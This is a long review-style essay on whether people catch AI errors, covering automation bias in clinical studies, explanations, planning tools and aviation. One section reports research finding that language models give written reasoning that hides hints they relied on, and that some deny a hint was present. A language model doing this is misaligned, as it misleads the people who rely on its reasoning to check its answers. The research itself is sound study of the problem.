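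When the tool was wrong, clinicians still in training made no correct decisions out of four, while fully trained clinicians got four out of six right (67%). The difference is statistically significant but rests on only these ten decisions. One of the two misleading records also contained a sentence, left in by mistake, stating that the child had autism. The tool suggested otherwise, and four of the six clinicians who saw its suggestion decided wrongly. Three of the six who read the record without the tool also decided wrongly, so deference to the tool cannot explain their errors.

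The clinicians were about as confident when the tool was wrong as when it was right, averaging 1.40 and 1.31 respectively on a scale from 0 to 2. Low confidence would therefore have been a poor way to identify decisions that needed a second look.

### Drafted messages awaiting a signature

In most of these experiments, clinicians were shown advice but gave their own answers. Biro and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary approval by giving doctors complete drafts to send. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 practising primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from fictitious patients and could edit each reply before sending it.

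Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One had a typing mistake in a drug name, and one gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. Another failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average. Even so, 90% of the participants said they trusted the AI's performance.

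Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least another 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would have counted those who edited as careful reviewers.

The physicians did not write any replies from scratch, so the study cannot show whether they missed errors because they lacked the knowledge or because they deferred to the drafts. The types of error give some clues. A doctor who overlooked a misspelt drug name was probably not reading closely, while one who passed on old vaccination guidance may not have known that it had changed. Only five of the 20 flagged the ketoacidosis. More would probably have thought of it if the parent's message had arrived without a draft, but that is a guess, which the study could have tested by having another group answer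 the same messages unaided.

Doctors may handle drafts differently in their own inboxes than in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots clinicians used few of the AI drafts and nearly always edited those they used. The simulation may therefore overstate how often doctors send a draft unedited, although an edited message can still contain the original error.

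People can also review machine-written text effectively. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that reviewers could compare the text with what the clinician had said. According to the same review, omissions are particularly hard to catch because the reader has to notice that something is missing. The drafts that missed the blood clot and the ketoacidosis had errors of this kind.

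### What experience protects against

Experienced clinicians did better than less experienced ones when given wrong advice in nearly all of these studies. They might resist bad advice more, or they might know more and so give more right answers regardless of the advice. The 45.5% that very experienced radiologists scored in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues fits either explanation. The eardrum study and *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* can help distinguish between these explanations. In the aneurysm study, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. In some cases the AI marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm.

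| Task and group | Correct without advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Eardrums** | | |
| Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| Doctors, up to 5 years' experience | 40% | 24% |
| Doctors, 6–10 years | 42% | 27% |
| Doctors, 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |
| **Aneurysms, false alarms only** | | |
| Inexperienced readers | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced readers | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced readers | 63% | 63% |

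For the aneurysm scans, "correct" means that the reader rated the scan as unremarkable.

In the eardrum study, wrong advice lowered every group's accuracy by 15 to 20 points. The most experienced doctors were still the most accurate because they had started at a higher level. Their accuracy on the three photographs fell by 20 points, although Hedman and colleagues write that they were not misled, based on a ratio that compares errors with and without the AI. In the aneurysm study, all three groups started at about the same level. The false alarms strongly swayed the inexperienced readers but did not sway the very experienced ones. Each group had three readers, so this result could easily depend on the individuals.

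The two kinds of advice may explain part of the difference. A mark on an artery directs the reader to one spot, and an expert can check it and recognise a harmless variation. A probability score for an eardrum gives the doctor nothing new to inspect. The results for the British screening readers fit this explanation, though nobody has tested it directly. Despite the readers' long experience, missing marks reduced their accuracy, but false marks did not. In the Milan study, experience only partly protected radiologists from following recommendations shifted by one category. The least experienced radiologists followed them in 41.7% of the cases where the advice came first, and the most experienced in 30%, but each group had only two radiologists.

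### From the test to the ward

The experiments planted errors far more often than software in clinical use makes them, as Sánchez notes of the mammogram experiments. The advice was wrong in 12 of 40 cases in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, in three of six for the physicians who received flawed chatbot advice, and in four of 18 in the experiment with drafted messages. These experiments can estimate what clinicians do when the advice is wrong, but not how often patients would be harmed.

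Researchers also can't simply multiply the results by a real system's lower error rate. Participants who notice several mistakes in an hour may become suspicious, so the tests may understate how readily people would accept a rare one. But participants may also be less careful when no patient depends on their answer.

AI support can improve results overall even when readers sometimes defer to wrong advice. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76), though they would have risen if the AI-supported readers had been missing many more tumours. The trial did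 not isolate how readers responded to the software's mistakes, but any harm from those mistakes was too small to cancel the gain in detection.

Written cases and photographs also remove much of what a clinician would use to check a recommendation. Every eardrum in the Swedish ear study came with the same two-sentence story about an 18-month-old boy. In a clinic, earwax or a squirming child could make the diagnosis harder, but the doctor could also test how the eardrum moves, question the parent or ask to see the child again the next day. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance and seldom tracked the effects on patients.

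The experiments provide even less evidence about whether clinicians can reconstruct the reasoning behind the advice. In the mammogram and eardrum experiments, clinicians recorded a category and, in some cases, a confidence rating. When the advice was right, they could have reached the correct category by reading the image or by copying the advice. Leroy and colleagues asked clinicians for the reasons for their decisions but did not score whether those reasons were correct. They analysed the information clinicians would pass on to a specialist, and found that trained clinicians wrote less and used more of the formal diagnostic vocabulary.

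The trial with 44 physicians went furthest in testing physicians' reasoning, because its assessors gave marks for the evidence for and against each diagnosis. But a physician who had read the chatbot's recommendation could repeat any reasons it contained and get the same marks as for reasons worked out from the case.

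## Experiments on whether explanations help reviewers

Software makers often display reasons with a recommendation so that the reviewer can check it, and FDA's guidance on clinical software depends on reviewers doing so. But an explanation can make people more willing to accept whatever the software recommends. If the software is usually right, that alone will raise their average accuracy. To learn whether explanations help people catch errors, researchers have to compare explained and unexplained advice separately for cases where the advice is right and cases where it is wrong.

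### What a reviewer would need to see

Suppose software classifies a photographed mole as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A full argument for that classification would include a visible feature, such as a ragged border, the reason it suggests melanoma, and the reason a harmless mole is a less likely explanation.

A heat map colours the parts of the image that most influenced the output. It can show a doctor that the software responded to the left edge of the mole, but not whether it responded to the edge's shape, its colour or a hair lying across it. The doctor would also need to know which feature mattered and whether it raised or lowered the score.

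Feature weights show which inputs raised or lowered a tool's score. A tool that reads patient records might show that age added 0.3 to a risk score and a blood test subtracted 0.1. The reviewer still has to work out why age should matter for this patient and what score the tool started from. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes research in which such displays made people accept AI advice more often, whether or not it was right, because the displays gave them nothing to check.

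Similar past cases let reviewers reason by comparison, and Lumbroso cites an experiment in which examples improved decisions but feature weights did not. For a fair comparison, though, the reviewer must also see similar cases that had a different diagnosis. If a tool predicts melanoma and then retrieves only melanomas, the reviewer will never see the harmless moles that resemble the current case just as closely.

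Written reasoning can contain the whole argument, including the case against the alternatives, but a language model can argue just as fluently for a wrong answer.

### Heat maps that revealed the fault

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps would help clinicians notice when an AI relied on the wrong evidence. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then decided whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each participant judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as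 likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw heat maps.

Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. Jabbour and colleagues could attribute that loss to the advice because the participants had also worked unaided. Dratsch and colleagues could not do this in their mammogram experiment.

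The heat maps gave participants good reason to be suspicious. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the heat maps highlighted signs of old age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Yet the improvement of about two points could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Heat maps may help a little, but even a 7.2-point improvement would not have cancelled the harm.

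According to Jabbour, clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A highlighted collarbone shows that the model relied on an odd part of the image, but the clinician must still infer that the model is estimating the patient's age and using it to predict pneumonia.

Heat maps may not add much to good advice either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% unaided to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when heat maps were added. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

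### Skin diagnosis by lay people and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting AI advice. Participants saw the prediction and the model's stated confidence, either alone or with a heat map, similar images, or reasons written by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. Nature Medicine published the final version of this preprint on 4 August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the main result for lay people is the same in that version.

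In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% unaided to 75.8% with AI. The table gives the change in percentage points for each display.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
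| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. The gain with written reasons was about 1.6 times the gain with the prediction alone, and the loss was about 1.4 times as large. This would happen if explanations mainly made people follow the AI more often. Written reasons still gave the best overall results because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, written reasons would do worse than the prediction alone when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

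The misleading text more often applied vague criteria to faint or partly present features than described features that were absent. In one case the AI called an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, and the text cited a mismatch between its two halves. A lay reader who checked the photograph would have found some asymmetry and could easily have taken it as confirmation.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors each reviewed 12 photographed cases of skin disease, most of them from four conditions, and gave up to three possible diagnoses for each. This task was much harder than the first, and without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. AI raised that by about 21 percentage points on average. Predictions with written reasons helped least, adding 17.7 points, compared with about 26 for the prediction alone. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance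 vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with no explanation, but in the preprint this difference could be due to chance.

Wrong advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. That may be true, but the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. Accuracy would also stay the same if a doctor replaced one wrong diagnosis with another suggested by the AI.

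A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative. More of the students than of the doctors were "deferential", meaning that they got cases right only when the AI did. This measure also has a weakness, since it counts people as deferential if they ignored the AI but lacked the skill to solve the cases it got wrong. The doctors were generalists, so the study doesn't show how dermatologists would respond.

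Among doctors given written reasons, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI answered first than when the doctors did. Accuracy after both rounds was about the same in either order.

Written reasons did clearly help the doctors in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI. If that held in practice, a clinic could use low confidence to choose cases for a second opinion. This would not have worked with the autism tool that Leroy and colleagues tested.

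### Misleading reasons given to medical students

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, studied people with less knowledge. They randomly assigned 111 medical students, who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations, to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam.

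Solan (2026), in *Study*, reports scores of 21% with no explanation, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. Both kinds of explanation raised confidence by about the same amount, from 1.42 to around 1.9 on a three-point scale. In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers were the option the explanation promoted, compared with 25% in the group without explanations.

The students scored 21% unaided, about what guessing among five options would give, so they could hardly do the task on their own. More surprisingly, correct explanations did not help. When given misleading explanations, the students chose the promoted option in about 64% of their answers (70% of the 91% they got wrong). If they had followed the correct explanations as often, they would have scored around 64%, not 23%.

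Deference alone cannot explain that gap. The correct explanations may have made the answer less clear, although the researchers matched the two kinds of explanation for length and format. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) note in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* that the students had no supervision and that ready-made answers can discourage active learning. That might explain why the students learned little, but not why they didn't choose correct answers that the AI had just argued for.

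The trial is therefore stronger evidence that misleading explanations do harm than that correct explanations are useless. It also had no group that saw the AI's answer without reasons, so there is no way to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the answer.

### When explanations improved decisions

Step-by-step reasons worked much better with experienced specialists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 cases to 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience. One group worked without AI. GPT-4 gave the others a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

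Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasons were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped the radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors. The next table shows how often radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis, or the first one on its list.

| Form of advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
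|---|---:|---:|
| Bare diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the text accompanying the diagnosis was correct. Radiologists followed far fewer wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasons than with the list, perhaps because a list of five possibilities seems complete. But they followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasons as with the diagnosis alone. Step-by-step reasons improved on the diagnosis alone mostly because radiologists accepted correct advice more often.

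Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasons also came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, instead of 15. An advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant effect when they compared only the cases in which all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong, but this comparison excluded some of the cases where the form of advice mattered most.

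Every wrong diagnosis in the step-by-step group came with a faulty explanation, but the radiologists still followed 30% of those diagnoses. They also followed 94% of the correct diagnoses that came with faulty explanations. This helped their scores, but it suggests that they often judged the diagnosis from their own knowledge without relying on the explanation.

Explanations seem most likely to help people find errors when they contain something the reader can check. Lumbroso cites work on language models in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while checkable sources and noticeable inconsistencies helped them distinguish between the two. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students analysed chest X-rays with different kinds of explanation. Text alone led to overreliance. Text with a heat map was the most useful combination, probably because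 a reader can compare the text with the region the map highlights. The benefit also depended on whether the explanation's correctness matched that of the AI's answer, and a badly flawed explanation of a correct answer could do harm.

Many studies show only that people trusted or liked an explanation. In one experiment covered by the imaging review, 118 non-experts rated three kinds of explanation in a questionnaire. They rated counterfactual explanations, which show how the input would have to change to alter the output, highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Those ratings do not show whether anyone caught more mistakes. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can increase trust in incorrect recommendations as well as correct ones.

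### Reasons the machine did not use

A reviewer can check a written argument against the evidence and find it sound, even though the AI reached its answer some other way. Suppose mammogram software gives a high score because of a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images, while its written explanation cites irregular calcium deposits. If the deposits are irregular, the radiologist is right to approve. But the radiologist has learned nothing about when the software will fail, and may trust it more at a hospital with a different scanner.

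Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt, through the written reasoning, to the answer. The reasoning is unfaithful if the prompt influences the answer by a path that bypasses what the model wrote. A common test adds a hint to a question, such as a note suggesting option B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the note, its written reasoning has left out something that changed its answer.

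In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models justified answers influenced by biasing features without acknowledging the influence. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises that work and a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that models trained specifically to reason mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), some reasoning models denied that there was a hint.

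Those models are now old. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2026 comparison of 12 models with downloadable weights, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did.

Making an explanation sound more human does not necessarily make it more faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to show which edits to a text would change their own decisions. Larger models were right more often. A prompt that guided the models with rationales brought the edits closer to the evidence people would cite but made them less faithful to the models' decisions. A reviewer therefore cannot infer that a model used a piece of evidence just because a colleague would have cited it.

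A faithful explanation is not enough either. The heat maps that Jabbour and colleagues used highlighted the bones that the biased model relied on, but most of the harm remained.

### Predicting the answer to a changed input

If people understand why a system gave an answer, they should be able to predict what it would do if the relevant evidence changed. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. They show someone a question and the system's answer, then ask what the system would answer to an altered question, first without an explanation and then with one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines the benefit as:

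simulatability gain = prediction accuracy with the explanation − prediction accuracy without it

If readers predict 60 of 100 altered answers correctly without an explanation and 75 with one, the gain is 15 percentage points.

In one example from *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, to explain a script containing a function called randomNum. The function multiplies a random fraction between 0 and 1 by the first number it receives, rounds down and adds the second number. For randomNum(10, 2), the multiplication and rounding give a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 makes the range 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

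The script's author had named the two numbers "max" and "min", which wrongly suggests that the first is an upper limit. Changing the names to "a" and "b" should remove the mistake if the names caused it, but make no difference if Gemma could not do the arithmetic. When Karvonen and colleagues made the change, the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. A reader who had been told that the names caused the mistake could have predicted this result.

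The same kind of question could show what clinicians understood about Jabbour's biased model. Clinicians who recognised the signs of age in the heat map should predict a lower pneumonia score for a younger patient with identical lungs. The answers would distinguish clinicians who missed the fault from those who saw it and still diagnosed pneumonia.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people and AI judges to predict a language model's yes-or-no answers after a question changed, for example from whether a cheetah could outrun a car to whether it could outrun a sports car. Explanations improved both groups' predictions. The weaker AI judge gained about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one about 15, since the stronger judge already predicted more answers correctly without explanations.

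Justifications written after the answer improved the AI judges' predictions as much as step-by-step reasoning did. This suggests that some of the benefit came from facts in the text, such as a cheetah's top speed, and that an explanation can improve predictions without accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, with less encouraging results. None of them helped an AI predictor do better than it did from the conversation alone. The tools usually picked up both the feature and the behaviour, but seldom the connection between them. The causal link was explicit in one tool's output for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the model's behaviour. Readers of heat maps have to infer much the same connection themselves. All the predictors in the experiment were AI models, so it does not show how people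 would use the three tools.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model can run the altered input instead of predicting the result. A clinician could change the patient's age and see whether the pneumonia score changes, without having to trust the software's explanation. But it is hard to know what to change. Their automated investigator ran 5 to 15 experiments for each behaviour it examined, and a complete investigation cost about one to two dollars. A radiologist with a few minutes per case could not run that many experiments every time, but a hospital could do so before buying the software.

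## Experiments with automated planners and coding agents

A clinician testing a diagnostic model has to guess which change to a case will be revealing. Someone reviewing a plan often has a better starting point, because they expected a different plan. If a solver puts an operation last and the reviewer would have put it first, the reviewer can have the solver schedule it first and compare the results.

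### Why this plan and not that one?

A full answer to "why is this the best schedule?" would have to rule out every other possible order, and there are far too many for anyone to follow. But a question about one alternative can have a short answer.

When people ask about a plan, they tend to ask why it was chosen over an alternative. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) draws on Hilton's argument that every "why" question contains an unspoken "rather than". Someone who asks why a vehicle took road A wants to know why it didn't take another road. If the other road would have been slower, the answer is that road A saved time. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) cites several studies in which people asked about plans in this way.

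An answer of this kind is called a contrastive explanation, and the alternative the user has in mind is called the foil. The software adds the foil to the planning problem as an extra constraint and solves the problem again. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) calls the result a contrastive plan. The explanation is the difference between this plan and the original.

Suppose an operating theatre opens at 8:00 and has three operations to schedule: a hip replacement (two hours), a hernia repair (one hour) and a bowel operation (two hours). Cleaning takes 45 minutes after the bowel operation and 15 minutes after either of the others. The solver's goal is to finish the last operation as early as possible. It schedules the bowel operation last so that no patient waits for the long clean. A reviewer who is used to seeing the bowel operation first asks why it isn't.

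| | Solver's plan | Plan with the bowel operation first |
|---|---|---|
| First | Hip, 8:00–10:00 | Bowel, 8:00–10:00 |
| Second | Hernia, 10:15–11:15 | Hip, 10:45–12:45 |
| Third | Bowel, 11:30–13:30 | Hernia, 13:00–14:00 |

The explanation is that putting the bowel operation first would make the day end 30 minutes later because of the extra cleaning. This is correct, but the reviewer remembers that the operation usually goes first because its surgeon leaves at noon. Nobody had entered the surgeon's hours. If someone had, the solver would have ruled out putting the operation last.

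Once someone adds them, the bowel operation has to end by 12:00. Three of the six possible orders satisfy this, and all three end at 14:00, so the half hour that the first plan seemed to save was never available.

The reviewer could spot the missing constraint from the explanation only because they knew why theatre lists usually look different. A reviewer who had never drawn one up might have accepted the 30-minute saving as a good reason. In that case, an accurate explanation of the solver's calculation would have helped get a bad plan approved.

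### Planning a day on Mars

*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Copilot, a program that schedules activities for NASA's Perseverance rover, and Crosscheck, a companion tool that explains Copilot's schedules to the mission's planners. On nearly all earlier NASA rover missions, planners had built the schedule by hand.

Planners could usually tell from the schedule which constraint was missing if Copilot put an activity at an impossible time, but it was harder to find out why Copilot had left an activity out. Copilot places activities one at a time in order of priority and never moves them once placed. It also adds activities that nobody requested, such as heating an instrument before use, which takes longer when it is cold. Copilot could therefore leave out an afternoon observation because heating for a morning drive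 had used too much of the battery.

Crosscheck takes two steps to explain why an activity is missing from the schedule. It reruns the scheduler on shorter and longer parts of the priority list until it finds the earliest point at which the activity no longer fits. Then it lists the times that each of the activity's constraints allows and looks for the smallest group of constraints with no time in common. Suppose an activity must start between 9:00 and 11:00, but another activity that must finish first runs until 11:30. Crosscheck would identify those two constraints, and a planner could widen the window or move the earlier activity. If the problem is energy, Crosscheck lists the activities that use the most so that the planner can consider rescheduling one.

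In realistic plans, Agrawal and colleagues never found a conflict that needed more than three constraints to explain. This helps make the tool usable, because a person can think about three constraints even when the whole schedule is too complicated to follow.

The science planners tried Crosscheck in weekly sessions before the rover landed. In most cases they could tell from its notes what had to change, but some of the terms were unfamiliar, and they needed some background on how Copilot works to understand everything on the screen. Agrawal and colleagues do not report how often the planners' diagnoses were right. The planners always began with a visible problem, an activity missing from the schedule. Crosscheck was not built to help them notice when a complete schedule was wrong because someone had forgotten a constraint.

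### Do people plan better with contrastive explanations?

In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of conflicts between goals. In their simplest example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. The system looks for conflicts, which are the smallest sets of goals that cannot all be met. It also looks for corrections, which are the smallest sets of goals to give up to make the rest possible. Here dinner and the match form the only conflict, and giving up either one is a correction. If the plan includes the match and the parent asks "why not dinner?", the system answers that dinner conflicts with the match.

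The task in the experiment was much harder, with 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. Each goal was worth points, and 131 people without special training had 15 minutes to find the achievable combination of goals worth the most points, with a bonus for coming close. About half chose questions from a menu and got answers built from templates. The others could ask questions in their own words, and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, translated between them and the planning software.

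Ten of the 66 people who used the chat (15%) and 9 of the 65 who used the menu (14%) found the best possible plan, which was worth 27 points. The average scores were 20.8 for the chat and 20.5 for the menu, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But chat users rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. Chat users who asked more questions tended to do better, though this may be because more motivated participants both asked more and planned better.

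Everyone in the experiment received some kind of explanation, so it cannot show how much the explanations helped. Fouilhé and colleagues left out a group without them because an earlier study had found that explanations of goal conflicts worked better than none. They also did not plant mistakes in the plans, so the results are about how well people search for a good plan, which differs somewhat from catching a bad one.

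In a pilot study, people struggled to think of questions, so the researchers had the chat suggest some. About 62% of the questions people asked came from these suggestions. A contrastive explanation needs a foil, an alternative to compare the plan with, and a reviewer who has no idea what else the plan could have been can't supply one. Suggested questions help, but they also mean that the software selects which alternatives the reviewer considers.

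*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a paper on software that chooses actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, found that contrastive explanations were significantly shorter than full ones. It also describes an experiment by Omeiza and colleagues on self-driving cars. People given contrastive explanations did not understand the car significantly better than people given ordinary "why" explanations, but they were better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

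### Pilots and a poor route

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested people with a bad plan. They asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute a simulated flight because of bad weather. They randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning tool.

In the sketching version, pilots drew their own route from point to point, and the computer calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. Another version could also propose a route if the pilot asked for one and set limits on turbulence and rain. The automatic version had all these functions but displayed a proposed route at the start.

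All the pilots worked through the same four cases. In the third, the automatic version proposed a route between two severe thunderstorms in Texas, although a route farther west was safer. The storms could have grown together, but the computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it calculated that the gap was clear.

| Version of the tool | Chose the poor route | Explored very different routes in detail |
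|---|---:|---:|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Route proposed on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Route proposed automatically | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With only ten pilots in each group, the difference between one and four could easily be chance. More surprisingly, the other column shows that pilots who saw the poor route at the start explored the most alternatives, so they had not simply accepted what was on the screen.

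The pilots thought aloud as they worked, which helped the researchers see what went wrong. Several who had the automatic version worked out a western route, saw that it had moderate turbulence near the end, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the computer's route without examining the storms on either side of it. At least one said afterwards that the western route was better. He could evidently judge both routes, but he had judged his own more strictly than the computer's.

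The first case shows more clearly why drawing a route can help. Of the 20 pilots who had a computer proposal available, 18 took the proposed route, which passed fairly close to a storm. Only two of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, and six flew farther from the storm. This difference was statistically significant. The sketching pilots had to choose each leg separately and, at one point, zoom in on the map to decide when to turn. This showed them how close the storm was, and they began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. The other pilots mostly looked at the whole route on a national map, where it seemed fine. Both routes were reasonable in this case, but the third case required the same habit of questioning the forecast.

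Layton and colleagues warn against attributing these results to "overreliance", which they call a shallow label. The term doesn't explain why pilots using one version of the tool thought about uncertainty and pilots using another did not.

Working without proposals also had drawbacks. In the second case, four of the ten sketching pilots went south around a storm, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than going north. Some had not checked the winds. In the third case, one sketching pilot flew all the way around the weather and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. The only sketching pilot who chose the poor route in that case did so by picking what looked like the best next leg each time, without ever comparing whole routes.

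The sketching pilots never saw the computer's proposal, so the experiment did not test whether people judge a proposal better after making their own plan. Layton and colleagues suggest having the computer show the best route of each type, such as one north of a storm and one south, so that pilots have to compare them. This resembles a contrastive explanation given without the pilot asking. They add that pilots might then consider only the listed routes, and miss a better one or fail to notice that a listed one is poor.

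### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

In the last of the four flight-planning cases, some pilots went north to save time and fuel, and others went south to be safer. Neither choice was clearly wrong. When several plans are acceptable, a reviewer may reject the machine's plan just because it isn't the one they would have made.

*Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (Hilburn, Westin and Borst, 2014) examined this with air traffic controllers. It used the term "strategic conformance" for the match between a machine's way of solving problems and a person's own. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) reports the experiment in detail. Sixteen controllers at Shannon in Ireland used a simulator to keep aircraft apart, at first without advice. A few weeks later they saw the same traffic with the map rotated and its points renamed, and a supposed automated system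 advised them on how to resolve each conflict.

The advice came from people, not an automated system. Half of it repeated the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half was a colleague's different but workable solution. The controllers said they had not recognised any of the advice as their own.

They accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues', and they responded about a second faster to their own. Both sets of solutions kept the aircraft apart, so the gap reflects the advice's familiarity more than its safety.

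Busy traffic had almost the same effect as familiarity. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that they did not fully evaluate the advice under time pressure.

The controllers also rejected 64 of the 256 pieces of advice based on their own solutions. They had solved those conflicts themselves a few weeks earlier, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain the rejections. To look for a better explanation, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, gave 14 Swedish controllers the same conflict four times. Most were consistent about the general approach, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of the other or behind it, but less consistent about details such as the exact heading. Some of the Irish controllers may therefore have rejected an old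 solution because they would have handled the details differently the next time. Some of the "own" solutions were also not exact matches, because the researchers had built them from a controller's usual pattern instead of copying a solution the controller had given.

The follow-up also tested whether controllers were biased against machines. Five experienced controllers received advice that supposedly came from a colleague in one session and from automation in the other. They accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, which left almost no difference between the sessions to analyze. But two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, which the 95% acceptance rate does not show.

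Nine trainees tried a display that showed more about how the aircraft would affect each other. They said it made the reasons behind a suggestion easier to understand, but the display did not noticeably change how often they accepted suggestions or agreed with them.

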